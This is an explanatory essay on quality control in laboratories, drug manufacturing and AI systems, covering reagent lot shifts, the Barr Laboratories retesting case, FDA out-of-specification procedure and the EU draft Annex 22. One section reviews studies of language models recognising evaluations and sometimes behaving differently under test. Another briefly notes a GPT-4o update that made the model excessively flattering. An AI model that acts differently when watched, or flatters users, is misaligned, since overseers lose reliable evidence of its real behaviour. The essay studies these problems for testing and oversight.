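Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of internal quality control in detecting significant reagent lot shift*, describe what happened at a hospital in Nanjing in November 2017. The laboratory's controls for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, had passed Westgard's rules. But several patients' results didn't fit their symptoms or their earlier results. A technician had started a new batch of reagent without comparing it with the old one. The staff then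 measured two controls and 20 patients' samples with both batches. These are some of the results, in micromoles per litre:

| Sample | Old batch | New batch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower control | 135.0 | 134.6 | −0.3% |
| Higher control | 449.5 | 445.0 | −1.0% |
| Patient 4 | 66.6 | 145.1 | +118% |
| Patient 10 | 132.1 | 237.3 | +80% |
| Patient 11 | 134.3 | 142.0 | +6% |

The 20 patients' samples read 34% higher on average with the new batch. Patient 10 had almost the same creatinine level as the lower control, so concentration can't explain why the patient's result changed and the control's didn't. Presumably the new reagent reacted with something else in the patient's blood that the control material lacked.

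The laboratory noticed the fault before sending out any reports, and remeasured all 360 affected patients' samples with the old reagent. The first results had a median of 102, while the daily median in the previous month had stayed between 61 and 70. A chart of patient medians would have shown the fault, much as a chart of recall rates would have in Aberdeen. The comparison that the technician skipped would probably have shown it too. In that comparison, staff measure five patients' samples with both batches and accept the new batch only if at least four agree to within 12%. Half of the 20 samples differed by more than that, so a random five of them would have led to rejection about 85% of the time. *Recommendations for the application and follow-up of quality controls in medical laboratories* advises against judging a new batch by control material alone.

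A control can also exaggerate errors. *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future* describes a Dutch scheme in which laboratories measured six enzymes in two kinds of material. One kind was commutable, meaning that it behaves like patient samples when measured. Depending on the enzyme, the laboratories' results had a relative standard deviation of 2.2% to 4.9% on the commutable material and 4.6% to 10.8% on the other. A laboratory could fail on the second material even if its patients' results were fine.

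### Proficiency samples and blind samples

People can treat a control differently too. US laboratories must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside organisation sends them samples and grades their results. Congress passed the underlying law in 1988 to make tests on human specimens accurate and reliable, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). Laboratories must test these samples "in the same manner as patients' specimens", according to the CDC's *Regulations and Interpretive Guidelines for Laboratories and Laboratory Services*. MedTraining's *Proficiency Testing Attestation* explains that the usual staff must run the samples with the regular workload, using routine methods, and then sign a statement that they did so. The Wadsworth Center, part of New York State's health department,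 adds that they must test each sample as many times as they would a patient's.

Averaging repeated measurements makes a laboratory much less likely to fail. Suppose single measurements have a relative standard deviation of 6% and the scheme accepts errors of up to 10%. A laboratory that measures the sample once fails about one time in ten. If it averages five measurements, it fails about one time in 5,000, although its patients' results still come from single measurements.

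The rule depends on the staff's honesty, because they know which samples come from the scheme. A blind sample arrives under an invented patient's name, so the staff can't single it out for extra care. It also tests the steps before the measurement, such as registering and labelling the sample. The organiser has to set up the fictitious patient and keep the result out of real medical records. If the material isn't commutable, the instrument may still respond to it differently than to a real patient's sample.

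Software can also be designed to behave differently during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. Measurements on the road exposed the difference. A language model might learn to behave differently under test during its training, without anyone designing it to.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

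Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine models whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model had an AUROC of 0.83, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. On agent transcripts, the highest AUROC was 0.95.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model did worse than a simple human baseline. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a human score of 0.819 from the same study. It compares that score with scores on chats, so the score probably leaves out the agent transcripts, which would explain why it is below 0.83.

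Newer models do somewhat better. *EvalDetectBench* asks a model up to five questions about each transcript, for example whether the purpose was to get a useful answer or to assess the model. The score is the share of answers that point to a test. On 746 transcripts, 12 models had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. But a set of questions chosen for one model lowered another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

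Much of this ability may come from recognising the format of a test. Nayan and colleagues also varied format and purpose separately, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best AUROC among the open models they tested fell from 0.714 on ordinary chats to 0.622 on these prompts. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. A model can therefore easily recognise a control prompt written like an exam question, but it may also mistake a real user's homework for a test.

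### Does it do so without being asked?

A model that can correctly say whether it is being tested may never consider the question while working. To find out whether it does, researchers usually search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports both kinds of measurement for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the table, an alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and replayed traffic is real conversations for which the model wrote a new last answer.

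| Material | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for covert misbehaviour | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
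| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The difference is clearest on the mathematics questions. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all of the transcripts as tests, but it hardly ever mentioned grading in its reasoning while solving the problems. Many control prompts are plain questions like these.

Such remarks have become common in safety tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic and two outside organisations found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found remarks about being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

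These rates are probably too low, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Researchers can instead check whether the model's internal numbers differ when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a difference in all six models it examined, with AUROCs above 0.7. But a model does not necessarily use a difference that researchers can detect inside it.

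### Does its behaviour change?

To answer this, a researcher has to change the apparent setting while keeping the task the same. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models the same harmful requests with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Both statements made the models more cautious, so they were not simply behaving well under test and badly in use.

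In another experiment, the researchers altered the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates tests from real use. The model complied with fewer harmful requests when pushed towards "real use" and more when pushed towards "test". *Xeno-Interpretability* cites an opposite result, in which reasoning about being tested reduced covert misbehaviour and removing that reasoning could increase it. So recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour, but testers can't assume in which direction.

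The effect on current commercial models is uncertain. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, reports that the share of alignment-test samples in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of its training. Earlier experiments had shown that these remarks influenced o3's measured misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The UK's AI Security Institute could not yet determine how much Astra's suspicion that its surroundings were simulated had influenced its actions.

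Evaluators have begun to discount some results for this reason. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios because it did not trust those results to represent behaviour in real situations. Apollo considers Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way.

Most of this research concerns safety tests, and there is much less evidence that models answer ordinary factual questions differently when they recognise a test. Routine checks are also partly protected because they compare a system with its own earlier results. If a model recognises the control every day and responds the same way each time, a fault in the serving software can still change the score. The larger risks are treating the score as an estimate of accuracy on real work and missing a fault that affects only real work.

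### Controls drawn from real traffic

The obvious remedy is to use real work as the control. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted the last answer and had a newer model write another. As the table shows, GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as tests about as often as it did real ones. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. The error arose mainly because the replay software differed from the real service.

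Replay works less well for agents, because other software has to imitate the files and services they use. When OpenAI used Astra to replay its employees' coding sessions, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original sessions. Other models had produced the originals, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 2.8% on the same tasks.

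The main drawback is the risk to privacy. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed it and removed identifying details. They also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from customers' own programs, so the controls represent some users better than others. Outsiders can use public conversations, but the average forecast error with these was a factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75. A company that replays its own customers' questions through a hosted model also has to send them to the host again.

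The other drawback of real conversations is that they need labelling, because they come without reference answers. An operator who only wants to compare two copies of a model doesn't need these answers, but to check correctness, an expert has to write them. Preparing new conversations also takes time, so the controls lag behind current use.

### Rotated controls and later review

An operator can also replace some of the controls regularly. This makes it harder for a host to tune its software to them, and staff can write the new questions without using anyone's private data. But a model can still recognise the test if every new question looks like an exam question.

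New wording can also change a model's accuracy. Nayan and colleagues rephrased questions about whether a model was under oversight, keeping the meaning the same. Even the mildest rephrasing significantly reduced accuracy in 13 of 36 models. A drop after a rotation may therefore come from the new questions, so the operator has to establish a normal pass rate for each one before using it. If this takes an expert 15 minutes per question, ten new questions a day would take two and a half hours. Replacing a quarter of the set each week would take less time, and the operator could still compare results on the questions that stayed.

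Later expert review avoids the recognition problem almost entirely. The operator picks a sample of real outputs after the system has produced them, so nothing in the input marks them for review. The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who sees only complaints can't estimate the ordinary error rate.

This remedy is slow. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs a day, of which 2% are normally wrong, and experts review 20 of them. In five days they review 100 outputs and expect to find two errors. If the operator sets an alarm to go off at six or more errors, it will go off by chance in under 2% of five-day periods. If a fault raises the error rate to 10%, the alarm has a 94% chance of going off by the end of five days, but by then people have received about 500 wrong outputs. The experts also have to read real customers' material, which may need permission. Reviewing 20 outputs at six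 minutes each takes two hours a day.

The operator can also use the reviewed outputs to test whether the control prompts are commutable. The operator runs the current system and a deliberately worse version, such as one with badly damaged weights, on both the controls and a few hundred reviewed real inputs. If accuracy falls from 92% to 80% on the real inputs but only from 95% to 94% on the controls, the controls are nearly useless for detecting that fault, whether or not the model recognised them.

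## The Barr Laboratories case and what to do after a failed check

When a control prompt fails, the easiest response is to send it again and carry on if it passes. Some drug companies used to handle failed tablet tests in much the same way. A US court ruled on the practice in 1993, and the FDA's current rules on repeat testing came partly from that case.

### The dispute over retesting

Barr Laboratories made about sixty generic drugs. FDA inspectors had criticised its testing since 1989, and in 1992 the government asked a federal court to restrict its production. Barr had already sued the government, complaining that the FDA was inventing rules as it went along. Judge Alfred Wolin's February 1993 opinion for the US District Court for the District of New Jersey, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, describes how much the two sides disagreed.

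The government argued that a batch fails if it produces a single out-of-specification result that the company cannot invalidate. One of its witnesses would have applied this even to one bad tablet in a million. Barr argued that a batch fails only when further tests confirm the first result.

When an assay failed, Barr's laboratory first looked for a mistake. If it found none, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average was within limits. With limits of 90% to 110%, results of 89%, 91% and 91% average 90.3%, so the batch would pass. But the three results differ by no more than the ordinary scatter of the method, so there is no more reason to believe the 91s than the 89. If the average failed, Barr tested a new sample from the batch, and the company released several batches because the new sample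 passed.

The judge rejected the government's definition of failure as extreme, since a bad result may come from a laboratory mistake. He also rejected Barr's two-out-of-three rule, even though other companies used it. The number of retests should depend on the product's history and the other results for the batch, and retesting has to have an end point. A company may take a new sample only if it has evidence that the first was unrepresentative.

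The judge refused to shut Barr down, but stopped it from distributing 24 products until it had validated their manufacture. He ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches that the government wanted recalled. One of the 12 was aspirin with codeine, in which one of the first ten tablets tested contained only 65% of the labelled codeine. Barr had tested fifty more tablets, found them all acceptable and released the batch. That test is meant to find differences between tablets, so fifty good tablets don't show that the low result was a mistake. The judge didn't order the recall of a batch of propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug, because Barr had documented the analysts' suspected errors and repeated the test with the correct standards.

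A footnote in the opinion suggests that seven passes out of eight might overcome an unexplained failure, though three out of four would not. BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) reports that some companies turned this into a fixed rule of seven retests, which had no scientific basis because the right number depends on how much the product and the method vary. The article also objects to requiring an investigation before any retest. If a company sets its limits two standard deviations from the mean, about one good result in twenty falls outside them by chance, and staff may blame laboratory error just to end the investigation. The first objection seems to me to apply only to those companies, because the judge left the number to scientific judgment. The second is reasonable where limits are that tight, but many assays are far more precise than their limits require.

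### Testing into compliance

Testing into compliance means repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failures. Suppose a batch really contains 89.5% of the labelled amount of the drug, the minimum is 90%, and measurements have a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single test passes 31% of the time. A company that tests the same batch up to seven times gets at least one pass 92% of the time. BioPharm International mentions cases with seven or eight retests.

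Some companies have continued the practice since the ruling. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported in 2026 that FDA had warned the cosmetics and drug maker Spa De Soleil about testing until it got passing results. The company had failed to properly investigate 51 results in little more than a year. *FDA Warning Letter* describes another firm that averaged three results instead of justifying the removal of a failing one, and then released the batch.

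### FDA's procedure

Under FDA's 2022 guidance, the investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the test solutions and tells a supervisor, who should not assume any particular cause. Together they go over how the analyst did the test. The supervisor then examines the raw data, checks the calculations, instrument, standards and solvents, and compares the method's performance with its validation and past results. They can test a suspected cause on the solutions they kept. For example, if they suspect that some drug stayed in the tablet, they can continue the extraction and see whether more comes out.

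An analyst who spills some of a sample should record the spill and stop the test. If they finished the test first, they could keep a good result and blame the spill for a bad one.

If the laboratory finds clear evidence of an error, it invalidates the result, and a retest replaces it. Otherwise the company's quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, leads a full investigation. It reviews the production records, checks whether the problem has occurred before and considers which other batches might be affected, including any already sold. If a distributed batch fails, the company has three working days to inform FDA, unless it finds in that time that the result was invalid.

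The investigation may include retesting, which means testing more of the original sample. FDA recommends that a second, equally experienced analyst do the retesting. The company must set the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it in response to the results. If nobody finds an error in the first test, passing retests do not cancel the original failure, and the quality unit must consider all the results.

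Resampling means testing other units from the batch. It is appropriate if, for example, portions of the same ground-up mixture give widely different results, which suggests that someone prepared the original sample badly. If the sampling method itself was inadequate, the company has to develop a better one.

FDA gives two examples of why an average can't settle whether a batch passes, both with limits of 90% to 110%. In the first, an initial 89 is followed by retests of 90 and 91. The average is 90, which passes, but the retests are so close to the first result that they tend to confirm it. In the second, an initial 80 is followed by 85 and 105. The average is again 90, but the results span 25 points, so they are weak evidence about the batch, and the measurements or the sample may be unreliable.

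A company may still release a batch after an unexplained failure. In FDA's example, the first result is 89.5 and seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1. The retests have a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the first result is almost 90 standard deviations below their mean, too far for ordinary scatter to explain. But FDA does not allow a company to throw out a chemical result merely because it is far from the others, since the distance does not identify the cause. The case for release also depends on normal production records, a reliable manufacturing history, and other tests of the batch that agree with the retests. Even then, the company should look for the undetected laboratory error to prevent a repeat.

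Averaging is legitimate when it is part of the method from the start. A method may require two or three injections of the same solution and use their average as one result, with a limit on how much the individual results may differ. The company chose the number of injections before it knew any of the results.

### Regenerating an answer until a checker accepts it

Many AI products generate an answer, run a checker on it and try again if the checker rejects it. The checker may be a set of software tests or a second model acting as a judge. If a faulty answer has a 0.3 probability of passing and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five faulty answers passes is

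1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Barr retested the same tablets, whereas each new attempt by an AI produces a new answer, which may be better. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that verifies mathematical proofs, retrying is harmless. But most checkers make mistakes, and the questions that need several attempts tend to be the hard ones.

Suppose a system receives 80 easy questions, which it answers correctly 90% of the time, and 20 that it always gets wrong. The checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The expected results are:

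| | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers released | 64.8 | 77.1 |
| Wrong answers released | 8.4 | 19.5 |
| No answer | 26.8 | 3.4 |
| Share of released answers that are wrong | 11% | 20% |

The retries add 12.3 correct answers and 11.1 wrong ones. An answer released after a retry therefore has a 47% chance of being wrong, but the user usually can't tell that it took more than one attempt. The operator should at least record the number of attempts, and might have a person review any answer that needed a retry.

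Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same problem in programming tasks. They used a benchmark's basic tests as the checker and a more thorough set to find the wrong programs that had passed. When they assigned a penalty to each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For a weak model and a high penalty, it was sometimes zero.

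The figure of 0.83 assumes independent attempts. If a model repeats the same faulty answer and the checker always treats it the same way, five attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Real systems fall between these two cases. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes a small Llama model that solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems.

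A second checker will also often miss the same errors as the first. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics questions were each marked correct by at least six of eight judge models. The operator has to measure the checker again whenever the model changes. On one programming benchmark, basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from a weak model and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

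Generating a fixed number of answers and combining them by a fixed rule is more like the chemist's replicate injections. An operator might always generate five answers, release the shared answer if at least four agree, and otherwise abstain. The operator has to validate the whole procedure, because voting doesn't always help. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, a simple majority of five independent answers is right 84% of the time. If it is correct only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. A limit of five retries can also be acceptable if the operator set it in advance and measured the error rate with the retries included. An operator would repeat Barr's mistake by validating single answers and then adding retries whenever too many failed.

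### Investigating a failed AI check

Suppose a company uses a model to read invoice totals and pays small invoices automatically. Clerks check 50 readings each week and usually find at most one error. This week they find four, which is above the company's limit. An investigation modelled on the FDA's could go as follows.

1. **Hold the affected outputs.** The company stops automatic payments, gives new invoices to clerks and holds any unpaid ones that the system has read since the last good check.

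2. **Preserve the inputs and versions.** Before anyone restarts or updates the system, staff save the invoice images, the outputs and the settings. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. They also list the exact model version, random seeds, tool errors and a log of changes. These records take the place of the chemist's retained solutions.

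3. **Test for a system fault.** Staff first make sure that the clerks were right. They then run stored control invoices a fixed number of times on the current system and, if possible, on an earlier version. If only the current one fails, they go through the recent changes.

4. **Examine the input and the task.** If the controls pass on both versions, a supplier may have changed its invoice layout. The company may also have begun to record totals without tax, so that a reading that was correct last month is now wrong.

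5. **Trace earlier outputs.** Say all four errors come from one supplier, which changed its layout three weeks ago and sends 4% of the invoices. The company has to review that supplier's invoices for all three weeks, even though the previous two weekly checks passed. A random sample of 50 has a 13% chance of containing none of them.

The company may disregard the failed check only if it finds an event that explains it, such as a clerk comparing readings with the wrong invoices. Finding no errors in another 50 would not be enough. FDA also worries that companies have dismissed past results too easily. In November 2025, it told Rhyz Analytical Labs to provide an independent review of every out-of-specification result the lab had invalidated for US products over three years (FDA, 2025).

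### How AI incidents are investigated in practice

Software engineers often repair a service before they know what went wrong. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. Among the serious ones, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code. They used improvised fixes for 22.4% and returned to an earlier version or configuration for 15.2%. Another 19.7% went away without intervention.

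This conflicts with a strict rule of diagnosing the fault first, but the engineers' order is often better for a service with many users. Returning to a working version can stop further harm within minutes. It can also destroy evidence, so staff need to save the logs and settings first, and it doesn't correct the wrong answers people have already received. A fault that disappears by itself is especially suspect because it may come back, as Anthropic's compiler bug could from one request to the next.

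The Microsoft data support investigating complaints as seriously as failed automatic checks. People reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Automatic alarms were also less reliable for generative AI, where 11.0% were false, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

There is less evidence on whether a formal sequence leads to better diagnoses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard requirements for monitoring and reporting, and describes incident analysis in AI safety as being at an early stage. Existing legal deadlines apply to much more serious events than a failed weekly check. The EU's AI Act allows between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident involving a frontier model,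 or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Where the chemistry procedure is harder to follow

A drug company usually keeps a batch in its warehouse until the tests are complete. People often use an AI output within seconds, and if an agent has deleted a file or sent an email, it may be too late to hold anything back. For less urgent work, an operator could hold outputs until a check passes. For example, a company that sends AI-written letters could collect them for an hour and post them only after the next control passes. This delays the letters by an hour and protects only against faults that the control can reveal.

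Repeating the failure is also harder. A chemist can inject the same solution again, but a model's answer may depend on random choices, the documents it retrieved, and other customers' requests on the same server. Saving the random seed helps only if the operator can recreate the rest. If a fault affects one request in 100, twenty repeats will all look normal 82% of the time, so a failure that staff can't reproduce may still have been real.

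The records may be gone too. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. An investigator who hears of a fault after six weeks may therefore find no conversations to examine. Longer storage exposes users to leaks, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even after their names are removed from the data. To reduce this conflict, an operator can delete customers' text early and keep control prompts, version numbers and error counts for years, since these need not contain personal information.

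Finally, there may be no single cause. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company thought that changes to its use of user feedback, memory and newer data had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem in combination. An investigator who reversed one change at a time might see only partial improvements. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight versions, and ten changes would take 1,024. The operator may have to return to the last good version, add the changes back in small groups, and accept that the investigation will end without a root cause. The operator can still apply FDA's rule for an inconclusive investigation by keeping the failed result on the record and counting it in the decision about whether to use the system.

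## The European draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

FDA's procedure for failed tests applies to any drug measurement, whether or not AI was involved. In July 2025 European regulators proposed Annex 22, an addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines specifically for AI in drug factories. According to the European Commission, EMA's working group of inspectors drafted it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of drug inspectorates.

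The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is six pages long and covers "critical" uses of AI, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, so it can't keep learning during use, and deterministic, so identical inputs always give identical outputs. The draft has counterparts to most of the chemists' checks, but it is much vaguer than the chemistry rules about what happens when a check fails.

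### Testing a vial camera before use

Suppose a company wants to replace its human inspectors with a camera and a neural network to reject any filled vial containing a fibre or a glass particle. An expert in the process first has to describe everything the model will receive as input, including rare variations. The draft calls this the input sample space. For the camera, it would include vial sizes, glass suppliers and the range of lighting. Where relevant, the expert also divides the inputs into subgroups, for example by production line or type of defect, because a model can do well on average and still miss most fibres.

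The expert then sets acceptance criteria. Under the draft, the company can't accept a model that does worse than the existing process, so it has to measure how well its inspectors do. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, an industry association, objected in its comments on the draft that AI may change a process so much that no direct comparison is possible (ISPE, 2025). The comparison is easy for vial inspection, but it takes many vials. Suppose the inspectors reject 85% of vials that contain a glass particle, and the model rejects 46 out of 50, or 92%. A model that was only as good as the inspectors would do at least that well about 11% of the time. If the model rejects 184 out of 200, which is also 92%, the chance is under 1%.

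Nobody may use the test vials to develop the model, and the people who train it should never have had access to the test data. If a company is too small to have different people train and test the model, someone who has seen the test data may work on the model only alongside a colleague who has not. The company also records how many times it has used the test data, because a team that tries twenty versions of the model on the same vials and keeps the best one is close to testing into compliance.

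During the test, the software records which features of each image led to the decision, for example as a heat map. If somebody had marked the caps of the defective vials with a dot, the heat map might show that the network had learned to find the dot. The software also logs the model's confidence in each result. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model report "undecided" so that an inspector can look at the vial. However, the experiments with image classifiers showed that a network can be very confident about an image unlike any it was trained on.

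### When the lighting changes

If the company plans to replace the lamp above the line, change control applies. Staff document the change and assess whether to retest the model, and they must fully justify a decision not to. This is like withholding the mammography software's results after an upgrade, and it can prevent the problem before the camera inspects any vials under the new lamp.

Change control doesn't help if the lamp slowly fades, because nobody has decided to change anything. The draft relies on performance monitoring to detect such changes, and gives a change in lighting as an example. Rechecking a sample of accepted vials would be a poor way to detect the fading. If one vial in 1,000 contains a particle and the faded light causes the model to miss a quarter of those, inspectors would have to recheck about 12,000 accepted vials for a 95% chance of finding even one that the model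 missed.

Running vials with known defects is far more efficient. Suppose staff send 20 vials with glass particles past the camera each morning, the model normally misses 8% of them, and the alarm is set at five or more misses. If the results are independent, a false alarm occurs about one morning in 55. If the miss rate rises to 25%, the alarm has a 59% chance of going off on the first morning and a 93% chance of going off within three mornings. But a line that fills 300 vials a minute for 16 hours a day produces more than 860,000 vials in three days.

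The draft also requires the company to use defined metrics for drift to monitor whether the inputs are still within the described space. This detects a fading lamp more quickly, because software can measure the brightness of every image. Suppose brightness averaged 124 during validation, with a standard deviation of 2, and the company sets its lower limit at 118. If average brightness falls by 0.2 units a day, it reaches the limit after 30 days. To find out whether that is soon enough, the company could dim the lamp on purpose before approving the model and record the brightness at which the model starts to miss particles.

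The brightness check can miss other lighting faults. If the lamp slips in its bracket, the images may be as bright as before while glare hides particles near the base of the vial. The images would pass the brightness check, and the morning check would detect the fault only if some of the 20 vials had particles near the base. A company needs both checks, though neither helps much with a type of defect missing from the test set.

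### Frequency, limits and consequences

The draft requires the company to monitor performance and inputs "regularly" but sets no minimum frequency. On the line above, a check every four hours leaves at most 72,000 vials in doubt after a failure, while a check every five working days leaves more than 1.4 million. If the batches are still in its warehouse, the company can probably reinspect the vials, which is an advantage over most users of AI, but the cost of reinspection depends heavily on the interval between checks.

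The draft also doesn't specify how much drift counts as a failure, whether a failed check stops the line, or what to do about vials the camera has already accepted. Under the chromatography rules, by contrast, results are valid only if the system suitability test passes. Even in the test before first use, a model that misses its acceptance criteria isn't automatically barred, but the company has to document, investigate and "fully" justify the failure. The annex would supplement existing rules for computerised systems, so a company that ignored a failed check would probably violate some other provision.

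Some of this vagueness is reasonable, because a limit that suits a vial camera would not suit a model that predicts the yield of a reactor. ISPE wanted less detail, and asked regulators to state what they expect and leave the method to companies. The draft could let companies choose the numbers and still require them to write down, before they use a model, how often they will check it, what the limits are and what happens if it fails. In its guideline, EMA already expects a plan with limits and test frequencies for the statistical models used in near-infrared testing.

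The draft leaves a smaller gap on confidence logging, which it mentions only for the testing stage. A company that kept logging during production could plot the share of vials classed as undecided each hour with almost no extra work.

### The exclusion of generative AI

Industry objects mainly to the limits on which models companies may use. The draft bars models that keep learning, models with probabilistic outputs, generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Companies may use generative AI for less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

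The draft does not explain the exclusion. The nearest thing to an explanation is a list of questions that EMA asked experts before a 2026 workshop, published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*. EMA asked how reliably guardrails (software that restricts or screens what a model does) can prevent or contain hallucinations and fabricated data. It was concerned about uses where a deficiency is hard to detect but could seriously affect patients. It also asked how guardrails can stay effective after the model changes, and what happens when they run on systems the manufacturer does not control.

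These are good reasons for caution, but they have little to do with whether identical inputs give identical outputs. A fixed network that misses a fibre in an image will miss it every time it receives that image, and so satisfies the rule. A company could run a language model on its own servers with the randomness removed, and the draft would still exclude it by name. Determinism has a practical benefit that the documents don't mention. When a deterministic model makes a mistake, an investigator can run the stored image again and see the same mistake.

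Bogdan Klimas argues against the exclusion in *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output*, a post on ISPE's blog. Klimas points out that trained people don't always give identical results either, and that GMP already has a way to deal with this. A company decides what performance is acceptable, tests each inspector on known examples, retests periodically and intervenes if performance slips. This qualifies the inspector without validating how they think. Klimas argues that probabilistic AI resembles an analytical test method, and a qualified operator even more closely, and that companies should treat it the same way. They would still validate the surrounding software in the traditional way, and would count retraining, new thresholds and different lighting as changes.

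### The Knapp comparison

Klimas uses the Knapp comparison as a precedent, which drug companies use to show that an inspection machine is at least as good as people. Inspectors examine a set of good and defective vials many times without knowing which is which. A vial's rejection probability is the share of these inspections in which they reject it. The machine then inspects the same vials repeatedly. In the usual version, only vials that people reject at least 70% of the time count towards the result.

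Here is a made-up example with 50 inspections of each vial by people and 50 by the machine:

| Vial | Rejected by people | Rejected by machine | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 50 | 50 | Yes |
| Large glass particle | 46 | 49 | Yes |
| Fibre | 38 | 41 | Yes |
| Tiny particle | 22 | 9 | No |
| No defect | 1 | 2 | No |

On the three vials that count, people reject the vial in 134 of 150 inspections (89.3%) and the machine does so in 140 of 150 (93.3%), so the machine passes. The company also needs to limit how many good vials the machine rejects, because a machine that rejected every vial would score 100%.

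The method works even though the machine's results vary. The camera takes a new picture each time, with the vial at a slightly different angle, so a particle may be visible in one picture and hidden in the next. Whether the variation comes from the picture or from randomness inside the model makes little difference to the comparison. Klimas is right that randomness alone does not prevent validation, because a company can measure its effect by repeating the test.

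The comparison is less convincing as evidence about defects it leaves out. The machine in the example is much worse than people at finding the tiny particle, but the result does not reflect this. An average can also hide poor detection of a defect that does count. If the machine had rejected the cracked vial 50 times, the large particle 50 times and the fibre only 34 times, it would have matched the inspectors' average while missing more fibres. The draft sensibly addresses this by requiring subgroups.

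### Are AI errors like human errors?

Klimas concedes that unexpected AI behaviour is not necessarily more frequent than human error, but can be more abrupt, more systemic and, without controls for drift, harder to anticipate. These differences weaken the analogy more than Klimas acknowledges.

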